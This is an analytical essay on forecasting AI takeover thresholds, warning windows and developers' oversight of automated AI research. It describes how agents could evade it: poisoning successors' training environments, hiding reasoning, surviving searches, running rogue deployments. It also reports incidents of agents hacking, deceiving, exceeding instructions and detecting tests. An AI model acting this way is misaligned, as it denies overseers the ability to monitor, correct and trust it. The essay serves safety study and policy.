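Some researchers who take the risk of AI takeover seriously think that systems about as good as people at broad skills, such as AI research and computer security, might exist for several years before much stronger ones. Past progress in games gives this view some support. Chess programs became comparable to human players in the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far superior. Go programs made the same progress in about eight years.

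Their opponents reply that in a narrow task the change can be abrupt. If a job requires recognising dogs in photographs with an error rate below 10 percent, a program with a 12 percent error rate is useless, but one with 9 percent may replace people at once because it is much faster and cheaper. AI research is broad, so the slow improvement of programs in chess and Go is probably the better comparison for the field as a whole, though particular tasks within it may be automated suddenly.

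A few years of human-level AI would make it obvious to companies and governments that something important was happening. People could study these systems to learn when serious misalignment arises, have them do safety research, and use them for jobs that they wouldn't trust to a stronger system. One participant in this debate thought that a three-year window would cut the chance of AI takeover to about a third. Another doubted that anyone could predict the window well enough to rely on it, and compared the problem to raising a dragon inside a city, where experience with the baby helps only so much because the first adult strong enough to burn the city still has to be friendly.

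A long window also fits badly with rapid acceleration. If human-level systems made research progress ten times as fast, three years would bring 30 years of progress at the human pace, and the best systems would probably not stay near human level for that long. Several years of human-level AI therefore require either a modest speedup or a very large gap between human ability and dangerous ability.

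Scarce computing power could limit how much AI speeds up research for a while. In a rough illustrative calculation, Greenblatt supposed that the first AI systems to match top experts would cost ten times as much as people per unit of work. A company with $15 million of computing power an hour could then run the equivalent of only about 20,000 human experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, but they assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models. Even at Greenblatt's higher cost, a 50-fold improvement in efficiency over a year would raise the 20,000 experts to a million, which suggests that the limit would last closer to one year than several.

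The hopeful scenario may also produce less warning. One researcher gave about a 60 percent chance that AI systems wouldn't *scheme*, meaning pursue hidden aims while pretending to cooperate, until somewhat after they surpassed top human experts at nearly everything. In that case, human-level systems would be fairly safe assistants, but the misbehavior people most need to see would begin only after those assistants had started speeding up research.

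### How strong the case is

The evidence supports this order fairly well if acceleration means a doubling of research speed. Anthropic had probably come close to that by October 2026, and no published test has shown a model surviving a serious attempt to remove it. But this puts acceleration ahead only of uncontainable action, since visible misbehavior had already appeared even by the stricter date.

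The forecasts differ on whether a tenfold pace comes first. In *AI 2027*, progress is already much faster than that when the company first suspects Agent-4. Greenblatt's two years begin at a pace of only 2.7 times by his formula, and AI could become able to take over before the pace reached 10 times.

The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Greenblatt said he defers a lot to engineers at Redwood and METR, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her November post. The forecasters share data, models and assumptions, so a mistake in one forecast may well appear in the others.

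Most of them also forecast takeover or the ability to win wars, so they are much weaker evidence that acceleration will come before an AI system can merely keep a copy of itself running on someone else's computers.

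## How the thresholds shift one another

Crossing one threshold shifts the others, so a warning window can't be calculated as a fixed gap between two of them. When a company hands its research to AI systems, it also gives them access and loses some of its ability to check their work, which brings uncontainable action closer. A company that catches a system misbehaving may slow down, which delays the acceleration of AI research.

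Automated research can therefore shorten the warning window both by speeding up progress and by bringing the threshold for uncontainable action closer. Suppose the two danger thresholds are 24 months of human-pace progress apart. If AI doubles the pace, the window is 12 months. If handing research over to AI also brings uncontainable action six months of human-pace progress closer, because agents hold more passwords and fewer people watch them, the window falls to nine months.

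### Access to the next model

An agent that does AI research works on the code, data and computers that will produce its successor. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters in July 2025. One participant, an employee of a frontier developer, described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Each environment gives a model a task and scores its attempts.

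A misaligned system with that job could write 30 of the thousand to reward a new model for covering up its mistakes. A person who checked 20 at random would miss all 30 about 54 percent of the time, and might not recognise the fault even if they saw one. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors in this way.

Nobody has caught a real system doing this on purpose, but rewards can go wrong by accident. For example, OpenAI's research model earned some reward for probing the systems around it.

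### Who checks the work

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text people would have to check if 10,000 AI systems doing research each produced about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Together they would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the AI systems would write about 1,000 times as much as the people could read.

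Staff don't need to read every agent's records, but a small sample can easily miss a rare event. About 1,200 agents joined the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack. If staff had read the records of one in every 10,000 agents, chosen at random, they would have had about an 11 percent chance of reading the records of any of those 1,200.

Monitoring software can choose which records people read, but then people have to trust the software. Lermen points out that alignment research has yet to produce a reliable AI overseer. People also check less once the first few results turn out to be right, as researchers documented with other kinds of automation long before AI agents.

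Staff may also lose skills. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. This saves time, but staff also learn how a system normally behaves by solving other people's problems.

On the other hand, automation can make oversight easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation widens the gap by producing more work to check and making each decision more consequential. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor agents continuously in a way that no employee would accept. Researchers who no longer write code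 have more time to check work, although they may spend it making models more capable.

Agents' records help only if somebody looks at them. Fortune (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own account, the company closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" in July. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which may more than make up for the extra access its agents have gained. Keeping up that monitoring would be much harder if research moved ten times as fast, because people wouldn't read any faster.

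The records may also become less useful. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in his essay *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes while reasoning, but agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

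Automated research could speed up the loss of readable reasoning. Lermen notes that an AI researcher trying to make models more efficient might adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words. METR's spring finding that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment depended partly on readable reasoning. Without it, agents might survive an investigation even if they had become no better at hacking.

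### What outsiders can't see

Developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it. If a company always waits three months, the public is three months of progress behind while research runs at the human pace. At ten times that pace, the same wait puts the public 30 months of human-pace progress behind.

Toner and colleagues describe a possible extreme in which research speeds up enormously inside companies while outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start operating in the world. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and that preparation should start now.

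The wider the gap, the more likely the first serious misbehavior will come from a model that outsiders have never used. The company's staff could then cross the visible-misbehavior threshold months before anybody else. A government's warning window would start only when the company told someone or when the damage reached somebody else's computers. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intruder in its systems itself. Kahn also reports that evidence emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Sabotage of an internal training run would probably leave no traces outside the company.

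In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. Among other measures, they suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. They compare this to how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear plants.

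### When misbehavior slows research

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

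This misbehavior occurred in tests, so it doesn't count towards the visible-misbehavior threshold, but it still changed a developer's plans. The delay was short, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

A slower release does not necessarily mean slower research. If a company withholds a model from release but keeps using it internally, AI continues to speed up its research and the gap between internal and public models widens. OpenAI has some protection against this because a model must now pass an alignment test before staff may use it. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

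Pausing training is a more direct way to slow AI progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack to its own agents. Growing concern about Astra's hacking ability also delayed the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

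Yet in mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back some of its largest runs, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to Kahn. The pause probably delayed the next model more than it slowed the research.

OpenAI's pause also affected only one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted this. If the first developer to build an uncontainable system is one that never paused, another company's two-week pause does not lengthen the warning window.

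Pachocki wants slowdowns to become routine. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If companies follow that principle, losing sight of what their models are thinking would slow them down. But a company could take the lack of visible misbehavior as a sign of safety and speed up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, proposes a stricter rule. It would require structured safety documentation before a developer continued any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The developer would then need evidence of safety to continue, not just a lack of visible misbehavior.

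Misbehavior can also give companies a reason to go faster. Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki replies, in effect, that companies should direct automated research towards alignment and slow down where necessary. He also notes that safety tools have often come from capabilities research. For example, monitoring chains of thought became possible only when reasoning models arrived. A long pause might therefore delay some safety tools too. But the defensive argument is weakest where a company's own agents are the threat, because the company could stop training them.

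### One skill behind all three

The thresholds might also move together because they all depend on an agent's ability to work alone for weeks, keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. This ability makes an agent very useful for research. It also gives the agent more chances to go beyond its instructions, and the agent would need the same persistence to keep a copy of itself running while people tried to remove it. If all three thresholds depend on this ability, training agents for longer tasks brings them all closer, and AI might cross them within months of each other.

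A shared cause would make the dates move together, but they could still be far apart. Suppose research can use agents that finish half their tasks, while an agent in hiding has to succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of the same length. If agents fail at a constant rate as they work, the tasks they finish 90 percent of the time are about 6.6 times shorter than those they finish half the time, a gap of about 2.7 doublings in task length. At Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of one doubling every 135 days, hiding would become feasible about a year after research did. If AI sped up its own progress until doublings took 45 days, the wait would be about four months.

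The evidence so far doesn't fit a single skill very well. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored almost the same at evading detection. It also behaved better in OpenAI's tests. After the July attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and left bait in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

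That result may overstate how well the model behaves. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Lermen cites measurements of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that found signs of this in 29 percent of test transcripts, while the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misbehavior rose modestly. GPT-6.1 Astra, built to work more independently, then did worse than OpenAI would accept. Across these three models, misbehavior didn't rise steadily with ability, which suggests that the inclination to misbehave depends a good deal on how a developer trains each model.

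Pachocki attributes the uneven abilities to current training methods, which generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones such as judgment and stealth.

This suggests that the thresholds could arrive in two groups. Skills that are easy to measure help agents double the pace of research, break into computers and start small rogue deployments. AI systems reached or came near all three of these thresholds between March and October 2026. Speeding up research tenfold and surviving a determined search both seem to need better judgment, so those two thresholds might also arrive close together. But weak judgment may not hold agents back for long. Pachocki warns that AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses people at enough of them.

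### Forecasting what developers can change

Companies can move the thresholds, so anyone forecasting which will come first also has to forecast what companies will do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that uncontainable action will come before a tenfold pace if companies continue as they are, and a 70 percent chance if they restrict automated research. If the two policies are equally likely, the overall chance is 50 percent. But a government deciding whether to impose restrictions needs the 30 and 70 percent figures, along with an estimate of how much time each policy would leave.

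The 70 percent is not an argument against restrictions, because the order in which the thresholds are crossed doesn't determine how much time people have to respond. If every developer held the pace of progress at twice the human rate indefinitely, any uncontainable system would come before a tenfold pace, because the tenfold pace would never arrive. People would still have far more time to respond than if research had sped up tenfold first. The same order could also result from carelessness, if agents escaped from a badly defended company next month.

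OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. Clear rules of that kind, if companies followed them, would make it easier to predict whether dangerous misalignment arrives before or after AI speeds up its own research.

A company can't reach a tenfold pace while people approve every step, so by then it will have given its agents wide access and removed people from much of the checking. Those agents could very probably start a rogue deployment, and this part of the forecast depends less on policy. Whether they could survive a search or keep a copy running elsewhere would depend partly on how well the company had monitored them and protected its models' weights.
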